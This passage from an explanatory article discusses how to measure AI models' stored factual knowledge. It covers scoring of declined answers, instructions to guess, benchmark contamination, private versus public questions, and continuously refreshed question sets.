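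| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Carbon's lead comes from declining questions that it would probably have got wrong. This makes its answers more trustworthy but doesn't show that Carbon has stored more facts. Fable's higher accuracy isn't good evidence that it has stored more either. If Carbon had guessed on the 37% it declined and got a quarter right, it would have matched Fable's 68%.

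To measure stored knowledge, a tester can tell every model to guess. *SimpleQA Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI on its own runs of that benchmark, reports that without this instruction Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding a note to each question that there is no penalty for being wrong. The average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1% among the models it retested. Epoch AI now reports plain accuracy, which is easier to compare between models but doesn't show whether a model can tell when it doesn't know.

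Guessing inflates accuracy less on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, because a random guess at a name or date is rarely right. An informed guess can still be right, for instance when it is based on an artist's approximate dates. Counting such a guess as knowledge seems reasonable if a wide range of answers is acceptable, but less so if the answer must be an exact day.

### Private questions and new questions

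Haas and colleagues published all their questions and answers, so anyone can check them for mistakes, but any developer can also train on them, even by accident. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on them. Testers also have to switch off web search, because models with search get nearly everything right.

A higher score on a public benchmark can come from more knowledge or from test answers in the training data. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model made 39% fewer errors on that benchmark and 35% fewer on FACTS Parametric. Similar gains on two sets of questions make it less likely that memorised answers explain most of the improvement. But Google made both benchmarks and both models, so a gain on a private test made outside Google would be stronger evidence.

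A private test rules out the simplest kind of contamination, since a developer can't train on questions it has never had. But to test a commercial model, the tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. The developer then has them, though not the official answers, and the tester has to trust it not to use the questions. Outsiders also have to trust the tester, because they can't check the private questions for wrong answers or shortcuts.

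Keeping the questions private doesn't stop a developer from preparing a model for the same kind of question, either. A developer could have a program write thousands of questions from the same legal and technical sources that Artificial Analysis uses, then train the model on them. The model would learn real facts, and the test would correctly measure that knowledge. But the model's score would overstate what it knows about subjects it wasn't prepared for.

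Releasing part of a private test lets designers check for contamination, because a model that has memorised the public questions should do better on them than on the private ones. When v1.1 came out, 86 models scored on average only 0.2 points lower on its public questions than on its private ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. This shows that the public questions are a fair sample, but it is weaker evidence against contamination. Jackson and colleagues had chosen the original public questions so that models would score about the same on them as on the full set, and any questions first published with v1.1 were too new for those models to have trained on.

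Such a comparison can also miss moderate memorisation by a single model. The original release had 600 public questions and 5,400 private ones. For a model that gets 40% right, the difference between its public and private scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a four-point gap could be chance. If that model had memorised the answers to 40 random public questions, it would get about 24 more right, which would raise its public score by four points and might go unnoticed.

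Comparing a public benchmark with a different private one is much less informative. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, and has been adding private ones to prevent "gaming". In the version released in October 2026, 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or answers. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, dropped from fourth place to ninth after the change. The drop suggests that the model had been prepared for public questions, but it could also reflect a change in the skills tested, since the new index adds benchmarks for coding and scientific research. Pearl quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who says that Chinese developers have not made mathematics and science a priority. Testers would need public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty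 to separate these explanations.

Newly written questions don't require the same trust in secrecy. A model can't have trained on a question written after its training ended, though it may have trained on an older one that asks the same thing. A new problem is usually enough for a reasoning test, but for a knowledge test it also matters whether the fact is new. A question about an event after training ended can show whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information, but not whether it recalls what it learned. A new question about an old fact is better for testing recall. Most of the original AA-Omniscience questions were of this kind, since the information needed for more than 98% of them was public before 2025.

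New questions are soon old enough to be in a new model's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that designers refresh continuously, or that draw their questions at random from a growing pool. They also advise testers to report the model's score on a related benchmark where it does well above chance, to see whether a gain on one benchmark extends to the other. Scores from before and after a refresh aren't directly comparable, because the questions differ. Most models scored lower on AA-Omniscience v1.1 than on the first version, although the models hadn't changed. To measure progress, a tester has to run the older models on the new questions too, which is possible only while those models remain available.
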